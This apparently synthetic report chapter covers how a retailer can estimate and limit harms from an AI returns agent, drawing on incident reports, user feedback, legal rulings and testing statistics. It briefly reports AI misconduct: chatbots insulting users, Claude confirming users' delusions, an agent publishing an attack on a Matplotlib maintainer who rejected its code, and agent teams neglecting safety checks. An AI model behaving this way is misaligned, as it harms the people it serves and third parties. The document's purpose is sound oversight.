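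The man in the video was provoking the interviewer, but a sincere applicant could also appear to talk nonsense. A poor microphone, or speech recognition that doesn't work well with an accent, could turn a good answer into gibberish before it reaches the model. An applicant with a strong accent who was then told they might not speak English would have good reason to complain of discrimination.

A month earlier, another AI interviewer had failed in the opposite way, by being polite about nonsense answers. Tech Times UK's *AI Recruiter Falls for 'Chick Bongo' and 'Raccoon Protocols'* (2026) describes how the comedian Graham Zip introduced himself as Chick Bongo and claimed "six years of sprucewood". The interviewer congratulated him on his long tenure at sprucewood. When he said that every pharmacist is a hallway, it praised his "unique way of navigating" his work, and it ended by promising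 to be in touch about next steps. An employer would probably hear about the hostile interviewer first, even though the polite one could be worse at choosing staff. As Tech Times UK points out, a single exchange doesn't show that such tools routinely make this mistake.

### What a screenshot can establish

A genuine screenshot proves that a failure can happen. But screenshots are easy to fake, and even a screen recording may show a web page that somebody has altered. The company can check its logs to confirm whether the model produced the output. Tencent's apology in January was better evidence that Yuanbao had written the insults than the screenshots were, because the company had a strong incentive to deny it.

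A genuine screenshot can mislead by omitting context. Someone can ask a chatbot to play a rude waiter, receive an insult, and crop out the request. Some products also apply a user's saved preferences or notes from earlier conversations, which may not appear on the screen. The dispute between Microsoft and Fraser is partly about such context, and publishing the whole conversation with its settings could resolve it.

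A screenshot also can't show how often a failure happens, because nobody posts the millions of polite replies. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day, and The Star knew of no earlier reports that it had insulted anyone. Suppose 20 million people each receive five replies a day. At one insult per million replies, Yuanbao would insult about 100 people a day. Either the true rate is far lower or almost nobody who is insulted reports it, and public reports can't show which.

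Tencent called the event a "low-probability anomaly", but that phrase doesn't explain the event because it would fit almost any cause. An explanation should lead to a testable prediction. We can't check even the claim that the event was rare without the number of insults and the number of replies, and Tencent's quoted statements include neither.

The cases are more useful as ideas for tests. Copilot's hostile message came after it had repeatedly failed to follow a simple request. Yuanbao insulted Jianghan while it was changing code, and insulted the man in Xi'an after several changes to an image. Repeated correction may make a conversation resemble the human arguments in a model's training data. Or people who ask for many changes may see more bad replies only because they receive more replies. The retailer can check its own agent for this problem by having a test customer ask five times for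 a correction to the same postage label.

### Feedback that companies have counted

A company that asks for feedback can at least compare the number of complaints with the number of chatbot replies. Meta did this in August 2022, when it opened a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the public. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that within a few days Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and that 25% of participants had given feedback on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages.

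| Reason for the flag | Share of replies | Approximate number in 260,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 0.11% | 286 |
| Off-topic | 1% | 2,600 |
| Nonsensical | 1.36% | 3,536 |

BlenderBot 3 is long obsolete, so these rates don't apply to current products, but they are still informative about how people give feedback. Three-quarters of participants gave none, even though Meta had launched the demo partly to collect it. Those who gave feedback flagged nonsense about 12 times as often as inappropriate replies, but the public controversy was about the offensive remarks. After a weekend of controversy, Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, called the replies painful to see and defended public demos as necessary (Fortune, 2022).

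A flag records one user's opinion. People may flag a correct answer because they dislike it, or press the button as a joke. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* describes a later release of BlenderBot data from adults in the United States who had agreed to share their conversations. The release contains about 6.2 million utterances and just over 155,000 pieces of feedback, including praise, or about one for every 40 utterances. The researchers paid crowdworkers to help interpret the data.

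Changes in feedback over time are also hard to interpret. Suppose the retailer receives 100 complaints in March, 90 about mistakes and 10 about rudeness. In April it fixes most of the mistakes, and complaints about mistakes fall to 40 while complaints about rudeness stay at 10. The share of complaints about rudeness rises from 10% to 20%, although the agent is no ruder than before.

### Harms that people like or don't notice

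People can report a harm only if they notice it. An insult is obvious, fits in one screenshot and usually reflects badly on the company rather than the customer. An absurd error is also easy to spot and often funny enough to share. Bad advice is harder to notice because someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell it from good advice. Flattery also tends to go unreported because people generally enjoy it.

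In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured some of these quieter harms in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest for three forms of what the researchers call disempowerment potential: users might come away with false beliefs, rely on Claude for moral judgements, or let it make personal decisions for them. The study mostly measures potential because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next.

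The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A conversation received this grade if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or gave the user fabricated information. In some conversations, users said that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude invented information less often than it agreed with something the user already believed.

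The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% in software development. A returns desk probably faces less of this risk than a service that discusses relationships, although some customers will still talk about their private lives.

The rates are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk or showed a related warning sign, and missed the rest. The second model's grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a grade that close could still confuse moderate with severe.

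Some conversations showed signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. In one group of about 50 such cases, people had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most still held the belief, and one thanked Claude for "saving the day". In 0.018% of conversations, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Many of them immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and some wrote, "It wasn't me".

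People who have come to believe in a conspiracy think Claude helped them, so they see nothing to complain about, unlike people who regret sending a message. Sharma and colleagues consider the rates of both harms likely underestimates, because someone who realises the harm later may never return to the conversation to mention it.

User ratings showed the same pattern. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only where users appeared to have acted, or made moral judgements, against their own values.

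These ratings have limits. Each one covers a whole conversation, so a user may have been grateful for a different part of it. Users had no safer reply to compare with the one they got, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The results are still strong evidence against using satisfaction scores as a measure of safety. A higher score after an update doesn't show that the agent is doing less harm.

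Training models on ratings carries a related danger, as shown by the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind that scores replies during training. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering ones, then used the scoring model to choose the best reply to each prompt. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as Claude's replies in general, so the scoring model didn't favor risky replies as users apparently did, but using it did little to reduce them.

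The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the roughly one year of data, most sharply around June 2025. Two new Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual, so their release can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users may also leave fewer ratings about those mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the total.

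The returns agent could cause both obvious and hidden harms.

| What the agent does | Why a customer might report it | Why a customer might not |
|---|---|---|
| Insults the customer | The insult is obvious and easy to photograph | The customer was rude first and feels embarrassed |
| Gives a refund deadline that is too early | The website shows a later date | The customer believes the agent and keeps the coat |
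| Approves a refund that isn't due | The customer is unusually honest | The customer gains from the mistake |
| Says a leaking battery can go in the post | The courier refuses the parcel | The battery leaks on somebody else |
| Agrees that a neighbour is stealing parcels | A relative reads the conversation | The reply feels supportive |

The people most at risk may be the least likely to complain. A child may not know that a reply was wrong, and someone in crisis has more urgent concerns. Posting a screenshot of a conversation about suicide also reveals something very private. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations.

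### Estimating events from reports

If an operator has some idea of how many affected customers report a problem, it can estimate the total number of events:

estimated events = number of reports ÷ share of affected customers who report

Suppose the retailer receives four separate reports of insults in a year and assumes that one insulted customer in 50 complains. It would then estimate 4 × 50 = 200 insults that year.

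Chance affects the number of reports, so the same agent with the same customers might easily have produced two reports or seven. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives a 95% range of 1.09 to 10.24 reports a year for the underlying average. At the low end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of receiving four or more reports, and at the high end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of receiving four or fewer. Multiplying both ends by 50 gives about 55 to 510 insults.

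That range doesn't include any uncertainty about the reporting share, which can matter much more.

| Assumed reporting share | Estimated insults | 95% range from the number of reports alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 11 to 102 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 55 to 510 |
| 1 in 200 | 800 | 220 to 2,050 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,090 to 10,240 |

The retailer's limit of one harmful reply per million allows about 58 a year. If one in ten insulted customers complains, four reports suggest about 0.7 insults per million replies, which is within the limit. If one in 50 complains, they suggest about 3.4 per million, and the agent is probably well over the limit. The retailer receives the same four reports in both cases, so it can't judge its agent without evidence about what share of insulted customers complain.

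An absence of reports is weaker evidence of good behavior than it looks. If the agent insulted 150 customers and each had a 1 in 50 chance of complaining, there would be about a 5% chance that nobody complained.

BlenderBot's 25% counts people who gave any feedback at all, in a demo designed to collect it, so it can't substitute for the share of insulted customers who complain. The retailer can measure that share by searching its logs for insults and checking how many of those customers complained. Insults this rare would probably not appear in a random sample, so a model would have to search most or all of the logs, and people would have to confirm what it finds.

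Suppose the search finds 60 insults, and customers had reported two of them. The estimated share of insults reported is 1 in 30, but with so few reports the 95% range runs from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 9. The estimate will also be biased if the search favours the kinds of insult that people report. If staff search only for phrases from earlier complaints, they will miss unfamiliar insults and probably overestimate the share.

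The share of insulted customers who complain can also change suddenly. If a newspaper covers one insult and the share rises from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10, the same 200 insults will produce 20 reports instead of four. Some of the new reports may concern insults from months ago, so the retailer should count them by the date of the conversation. It should also count two complaints about the same reply as one event.

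This method is much less useful for harmful responses that users like. If almost nobody complains when an agent confirms a delusion, the reporting share is close to zero, and the estimate depends almost entirely on a guess at that share. Sharma and colleagues found these harms by examining conversations whether or not anyone had complained.

### Incident databases and press attention

Public incident databases collect cases from many companies, so an operator can learn from failures in other products. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs one that includes both Yuanbao cases. Each entry has a summary, a list of news articles, and labels for the type of harm, the people affected and the task the AI was doing. A retailer could search for customer service failures and turn them into test conversations.

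An entry is only as reliable as the reporting behind it. The AI-generated text in the OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* says that Tencent "confirmed" a rare model anomaly, then treats that anomaly as the direct cause of the harm. Tencent's description was vague, and the text adds no new evidence to support using it as an explanation. The OECD warns readers not to present the information as its official view.

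Automatic labels can also make similar cases look different. In both the January and February cases, the same chatbot insulted a user who had asked for changes. The January entry lists only psychological harm and places the case in the IT infrastructure industry. The OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* adds harm to human or fundamental rights and places the February case in media and marketing. Incident counts by industry or type of harm will therefore partly reflect how the software labelled each case.

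The AI Incident Database, another public collection, reproduces text from the Fortune article about BlenderBot's offensive remarks. Archiving articles is useful because posts disappear and companies change their statements. But a database built from news coverage reflects what reporters choose to cover, and they favour well-known companies and lines that make good headlines. A chatbot that says "Please die" is more likely to be reported than one that gives a refund deadline that is wrong by two days, so a customer who loses £40 because of the wrong date will probably never appear in any database.

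News coverage can also make a type of failure seem to be spreading. Stories about the two AI interviewers appeared within a month of each other in 2026. AI interviewers may have become worse that autumn, or more companies may have started using them. The first video may also have encouraged other people to try talking nonsense to one, or made editors more interested in the second. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of entries in a database, because nobody has counted how many interviews went normally.

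## Setting the scope of the review: duties, permissions and limits

A retailer can't test its returns agent until somebody has written down what the agent does, which outputs count as harmful, and how many of them the company will accept. Writing this down before the tests also stops anyone from adjusting the definitions to suit the results.

### Describing the agent

The description starts with the people who will use the agent, including those the retailer didn't plan for. Anyone who opens the website can type into the chat box, so some users will be children and some will be in serious trouble. In Claude, about one in 300 conversations involved severe vulnerability. People presumably confide less often in a retailer's returns agent, but even at a rate of one in 3,000, about seven of the retailer's 20,000 daily conversations would involve severe vulnerability, or about 2,400 a year.

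| Item | Returns agent | What the reviewers should check |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers, people returning gifts, children using a parent's account | Whether replies are safe for a reader of any age |
| Languages | English and Welsh | The failure rate in each |
| Channels | Website chat and a phone line | What the agent does when speech recognition garbles a sentence |
| Data | Orders, addresses, the returns policy, courier notices | Whether it can reveal one customer's details to another |
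| Tools | Order lookup, postage labels, small refunds, emails | What happens when it uses each one wrongly |

The documents need a separate list. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find. In *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report for the American non-profit MITRE, Stanley and Lettie (2024) explain that as the collection grows, the search becomes more likely to miss a relevant page, and the model may misdescribe its sources or contradict them. If last year's Christmas returns policy is still in the retailer's collection, the agent may well quote it.

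New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity in October 2023. Some of its answers conflicted with the city's own policies on basic topics and could have led people to break the law. According to Stanley and Lettie, the city responded by adding a disclaimer and describing the launch as a period of testing. People who read a disclaimer learn that an answer may be wrong, but they still don't know which answers to distrust.

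The description should also list what the agent doesn't do, such as give medical advice or discuss a customer's marriage. If the retailer later adds a language or a tool, the description is out of date and the reviewers need to look at the agent again.

### Defining harm

Past failures are a good source of definitions. Stanley and Lettie searched the AI Incident Database in June 2024 and found 135 incidents that mentioned chatbots or language models. They kept the 52 in which something the system generated had caused harm or could have done so, and sorted the risks into ten categories:

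- false information
- commitments the company didn't intend
- information that helps someone do something dangerous or illegal
- bad or unhelpful advice
- leaks of confidential data
- toxic or disrespectful content
- biased statements
- attempts to fill an unsuitable role, such as posing as a human
- emotional bonds with users
- taking part in a user's violent or abusive fantasies

A retailer would probably think of insults and wrong deadlines on its own. It might overlook commitments, even though an agent that can promise refunds will eventually promise one it shouldn't.

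Graders can still disagree about what belongs in a category. One may count sarcasm as disrespectful while another does not. Giving graders borderline examples in advance prevents many of these disputes.

| Harm | Counts as a failure | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Rudeness | "As I have now explained twice, the deadline was Friday." | "The deadline was Friday, so I can't approve this refund." |
| Unsafe handling advice | "Tape over the leak and post it in a padded bag." | "Please don't post a leaking battery." |
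| Unauthorised commitment | Promising a £300 refund when the agent's limit is £50 | Saying that a colleague will decide about the £300 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Agreeing with a customer who writes that everyone would be better off without them | Treating "this kettle will be the death of me" as a joke |

Some replies don't fit any of these rows. If a customer mentions wanting to die and the agent processes the refund without responding to that, the reply doesn't encourage self-harm, but most people would call it a serious failure. The retailer could define a missed crisis as a separate harm with its own limit. Adding missed crises to the self-harm row would hide the difference between an agent that ignores distress and one that makes it worse.

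### Severity levels and the person who can stop the launch

A severity level is a grade of harm with its own maximum failure rate. Three levels are probably enough for the returns agent. Rudeness belongs in the lowest, since an apology usually repairs it. Outright insults and unsafe handling advice belong in the middle because they can humiliate or injure someone, and encouragement of self-harm belongs at the top.

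The severity level should depend on the worst plausible result of the reply, not its tone. A cheerful message telling someone to mail a leaking battery is more serious than a sarcastic one about a deadline. Graders who read thousands of replies can forget this.

The retailer should also name one person who can stop the launch, and a deputy for when that person is away. The review document should name that person and list the evidence they must see before approving anything. A committee can advise but shouldn't make the decision, because each member may assume that somebody else has read the worst transcripts. The named person's pay shouldn't depend on the launch date.

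### What the operator owes its customers

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerns an ordinary question about a refund. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

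In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

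Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. The standard was reasonable care, so a company isn't automatically liable for every wrong answer. But Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so we can't tell from this case how much a careful record of testing would have helped.

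The Moffatt ruling also has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. In a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it "a low-level decision" that analyses the problem rather superficially. Even so, a retailer would be unwise to plan on a court accepting the argument that failed for Air Canada.

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the case. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot app about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot insisted that the address was right, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, and the court dismissed the claim. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final.

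The court treated generative AI as a service, so strict product liability didn't apply. The company could be liable only if its own conduct was at fault, and an error alone wasn't enough. The court also held that the chatbot's promise of ¥100,000 didn't bind the company, because the chatbot can't act as the company's agent or express its intentions. Liang adds that companies have so far defeated such claims when they could show strong controls, prominent warnings and reasonable technical safeguards.

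Both decisions depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care, so they are more alike than their results suggest. The circumstances were very different, though. The Hangzhou chatbot was a general app answering a question about somebody else's campus, while Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own policy to a paying customer. The returns agent looks much more like Air Canada's. It can also approve refunds, so the retailer would have trouble arguing that the agent's promises don't count.

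New York City has proposed rules specifically for customer service. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that companies would have to disclose their automated systems and let customers choose to speak to a person. Fines would start at $525 for a first violation and reach $3,500 for the third. The rules would cover any company doing business in the city. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, they would also apply to ordinary phone menus and require the disclosure at the start.

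The duty to offer a person leaves companies some leeway. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, explains that the city would presume a company was breaking the rule if it offered no route to a human, but the company could rebut that presumption. If no staff were free, it could offer an alternative, such as a callback with a stated timeframe. The draft would also prevent companies from using their reliance on a technology as a defence, which is similar to the tribunal's response to Air Canada.

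The draft chatbot rule was published on 20 October 2026, with a public hearing set for 19 November. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert dated two days before the hearing, still lists it as proposed. The rule has no effective date, and the city has promised a transition period once it takes effect.

The draft's counting requirement is worth copying now. At least once a year, companies would have to count how many automated conversations they resolved without a human and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Brinsa points out that if a company counts only the conversations that never reached staff, a customer who gives up looks the same as a satisfied one. The city cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbot users got returns and cancellations resolved 58% of the time, but billing disputes only 17%. Chatbots have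 improved a great deal since then, but the gap is a good reason to test disputes about money separately.

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, two weeks after the European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't legally binding. According to Glenbrook's summary, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, systems that interact directly with people must tell them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the duty covers AI agents as well as chatbots but excludes simple rule-based answers. A phone menu that New York would regulate may therefore fall outside it.

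This duty belongs to the "provider", a term the Act uses differently from this report. Under the Act, a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name can be the provider, even if it rents the underlying model. The retailer therefore shouldn't assume that the model's supplier will handle disclosure. A one-sentence disclosure at the start of every chat is easy to add and would do much to satisfy both the EU and New York.

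California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires operators to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to give extra reminders to users they know are minors. The law excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so the returns agent probably falls outside it. That would be harder to argue if the retailer gave the agent a personality and encouraged customers to come back for a chat.

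New York State's new law, S9051B, may reach further. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), Brinsa argues that the law's definition can include general-purpose assistants, and that its protections for children apply to every user until the company establishes that the user is an adult. A retailer with customers in New York should get legal advice on whether the law applies to a returns-desk agent.

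The model's provider adds its own rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists protections that operators can't remove, such as pointing users to emergency services when a life is at risk. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in employment and other areas without human review. This rule matters more to an employer using an AI job interviewer than to a returns desk. Providers revise their rules, so the retailer should keep a dated copy of the version it checked.

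### Official guidance before launch

Governments have also published voluntary guidance. The generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency, covers twelve risks and suggests many actions, including setting minimum thresholds and using them to decide whether to deploy. NIST leaves the numbers to the organisation, which is sensible, because an organisation can't work out a tolerable rate of dangerous medical advice from a tolerable rate of rudeness.

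Singapore's starter kit for testing language model applications is narrower and easier for a small team to use. It focuses on testing the finished application, including for invented facts, undesirable content and data leaks. Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents starts earlier, at the design stage. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and autonomy and deciding when a person must approve an action.

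For the returns agent, the framework for agents is the best place to begin. If the retailer decides that the agent will never send free-text emails, nobody has to work out how to test those emails. The starter kit is useful for checking what the agent is still allowed to do, and the person in charge can compare the results with NIST's thresholds.

### What the agent may do

A returns agent can do harm even when everything it writes is harmless, for example by sending a refund to the wrong account. For each tool the agent can use, the reviewers need to know who could be affected, whether the retailer can undo the action, how much the agent can do before software stops it, and when a person must approve the action.

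| Tool | Who is affected | Can the retailer undo it? | Cap | When a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | The customer and anyone named on the order | No, once the agent has revealed the details | Only the logged-in customer's orders | Not needed within the cap |
| Issue a postage label | The customer and the courier's staff | Yes, until the customer posts the parcel | One per item | For batteries and other hazardous goods |
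| Approve a refund | The customer and the retailer | Only with difficulty | £50 per order and £30,000 a day in total | Above £50 |
| Send an email | The recipient | No | Fixed templates, sent to the address on the order | For any free text |

The agent needs a cap on the total as well as on each action. Suppose it normally approves 1,000 refunds a day at an average of £20, or £20,000 a day. A faulty update then makes it approve £50 in each of its 20,000 daily conversations. Every refund is within the individual limit, but the day's total is £1 million. A daily cap of £30,000 would stop the refunds early and alert someone.

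The refund software should enforce the caps, because it can reject any refund above the limit. A system prompt instruction such as "never refund more than £50" is still useful because it usually stops the agent from promising more, but the model will occasionally fail to follow it.

Human approval works only if the employee has time to think. Checking 300 large refunds a day at a minute each takes five hours, and if 299 of them are fine, the employee may soon start approving them without reading. It is better to save approval for unusual or irreversible actions and use caps to control the rest. The employee also needs the power to fix the problem. Brinsa describes a customer who finally reaches a representative, only to find that the representative can't reverse the charge.

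The list of affected people has to include people who don't use the agent, as a case from February 2026 shows. An AI agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library that volunteers maintain. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name and speculating about his motives. He had never chosen to use the agent, and deleting the post later couldn't remove every copy.

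It is hard to establish from outside how much the agent's owner had influenced its behaviour. It is easier to assess the agent's permissions, which let it publish under its own account without anyone reading the post first. A retailer creates a similar risk if it lets its agent answer public reviews of the shop, because an insult posted there names its target publicly instead of reaching one customer in a private chat. Until the retailer has good evidence about those replies, a person should approve each one.

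### When several agents share the work

Retailers can increasingly divide a job among several agents. One might talk to the customer, another check the policy, and a third issue the refund. Testing each agent on its own may miss a problem that appears only when they work together.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

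The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents would give up.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A model that works safely in a team on one task may not do so on another.

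The transcripts suggest one explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the software. They were less likely to test the whole system, to notice that it would miss sick patients, or to fix the problem once they had noticed. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage over the team was about 24 points, which fell to about 4 after the researchers controlled for those three behaviours.

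That is good evidence for the sepsis task, with some reservations. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most effective approach combined a safety document for the whole system, written by the manager, with one agent responsible for the system's safety and permitted to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent given its own safety instructions. On the news task, Opus 4.6 still scored about 8 points below its single-agent result.

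Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and a returns desk seldom faces such a stark choice between safety and cost. But the retailer can easily copy the remedy by making one agent responsible for checking the final reply and the action together, giving it the power to block both, and testing the assembled team. Researchers have long studied diffusion of responsibility in people too, which is another reason to name one person who can stop the launch.

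### Working out the limits

The retailer can now assign a number to each severity level. It has 160,000 replies a day, or 58.4 million a year, and uses the earlier rate of one in a million for insults and unsafe handling advice.

| Harm | Maximum failure rate | Allowed per day | Allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness | 1 in 100,000 replies | 1.6 | 584 |
| Insults and unsafe handling advice | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 58 |
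| Encouragement of self-harm | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.016 | About 6 |

The limit on rudeness seems reasonable. Human staff are sometimes rude too, and the retailer can measure how often by grading a sample of their old chats under the same definition. If staff are rude once in 5,000 messages, an agent at the limit would be rude one-twentieth as often. Staff records are less helpful for grave harms, since a company wouldn't use the record of an employee who encouraged customers to hurt themselves as a standard to meet.

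Six encouragements of self-harm a year are much harder to accept. The rate of one in ten million also makes the risk look smaller than it is for the people who face it, because nearly all the replies it counts go to customers asking about products such as kettles and coats. If 2,400 conversations a year involve someone in serious distress, and all six failures occur among them, the rate is one in 400 of those conversations, which few managers would approve.

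The retailer could demand a lower failure rate, but limiting such replies to an expected one in ten years would require a rate of about 1 in 584 million, which no test before launch could confirm. The stricter number would make the review document look better but wouldn't make anyone safer.

A better option is to reduce the number of dangerous conversations that the model handles. Stanley and Lettie recommend that a chatbot give preapproved responses to high-stakes questions and use the language model for the rest. When a customer mentions suicide, the returns agent could stop generating text, show a message written by people with suitable training, and pass the conversation to a member of staff.

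If the software recognises 95% of these conversations, and those it misses are no more dangerous than the rest, the expected number of harmful replies falls from about six a year to 0.3, or one every three to four years. The missed conversations may be more dangerous, though, because indirect or unusual messages are harder both to recognise and to answer well. Even so, the retailer would get a large reduction without making the model safer.

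If the software also stops one in 1,000 ordinary conversations by mistake, staff will have to look at about 20 a day, and the message will puzzle a few customers who were joking about their kettle. These are small problems. A bigger one is that someone in danger may write at three in the morning, when no staff are free. New York's draft would let a company offer a callback in that case, which is fine for a late parcel but not for an emergency. The prepared message therefore has to include a crisis line that is open at that hour in the customer's country.

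Narrowing the agent's task can go too far. A widow who mentions her husband while returning his coat doesn't need a crisis line, and ending the chat at the word "died" would be cruel. The retailer could let the agent offer brief condolences and continue with the return, and have a member of staff take over if she wants to talk. The borderline examples should include conversations like hers.

### Should grave harms have a numerical limit at all?

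Some people object to any numerical limit on encouragement of self-harm. A limit of six cases a year looks like permission for six, and a team that has met it may stop looking for improvements. It also implies that the company can offset a death against thousands of quick refunds, although a low average doesn't help the person who was harmed. And if nobody can verify before launch that the agent meets the limit, setting one may give managers unearned confidence.

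These objections are serious, but the agent will have some failure rate whether or not anyone writes down a limit. A rule of "never" therefore can't guide the decision unless the company is willing not to launch. Setting a number at least makes managers work out what they are accepting. In this case, the arithmetic showed why the retailer should take the model out of these conversations.

The objections do show that a limit can't be the only rule. The retailer can block the launch if evidence shows a rate above the limit, but a rate below it doesn't excuse any single case. The retailer still needs to investigate every encouragement of self-harm, and should take any reasonable step that would make another less likely. Customers and courts will judge the company in much the same way. Moffatt won because Air Canada's chatbot gave one wrong answer, and the tribunal didn't consider how many correct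 answers the chatbot had given.

For some products, the right decision is not to launch. A helpline may have good reason to let a model talk to people in distress if it has evidence that the model helps them, but a retailer's returns desk has no such reason. If the retailer can't build a dependable way to recognise conversations with people in distress and hand them to a person, it could offer a form with fixed choices instead of an open chat box. Customers would lose some convenience but could still return their purchases.

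## How many tests are enough

Suppose the retailer sends its returns agent 3,000 test messages and finds nothing harmful in the replies. The agent could still be producing 160 harmful replies a day. A clean result only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and after 3,000 tests that limit is still far above the one in a million the retailer set for insults and unsafe handling advice.

### What a clean result rules out

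If every reply has the same chance p of being harmful, and the replies are independent, the chance that n replies are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate they can't rule out:

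p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean replies, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 1 in 1,000, or 160 of the agent's 160,000 daily replies. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean replies.

This is called a 95% confidence bound because an agent with a failure rate above it would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent's failure rate is below the bound. To reduce the 5% to 1%, a company needs about 4.6 million clean replies instead of 3 million.

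The same formula shows how much a small test can miss. If an agent fails once in 10,000 replies, the probability that 1,000 tests will find no failures is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. At the retailer's volume, that agent would produce 16 harmful replies a day.

Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in two million replies is twice as safe as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of passing 3 million tests without a failure. Even an agent ten times safer than the limit would be rejected about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures reduces this problem. If the retailer allows one failure, it needs about 4.7 million tests to show a rate below one in a million, and if it allows three, it needs about 7.8 million. It has to choose the number of allowed failures before it starts, because extending the test whenever a failure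 appears gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

### When a few failures turn up

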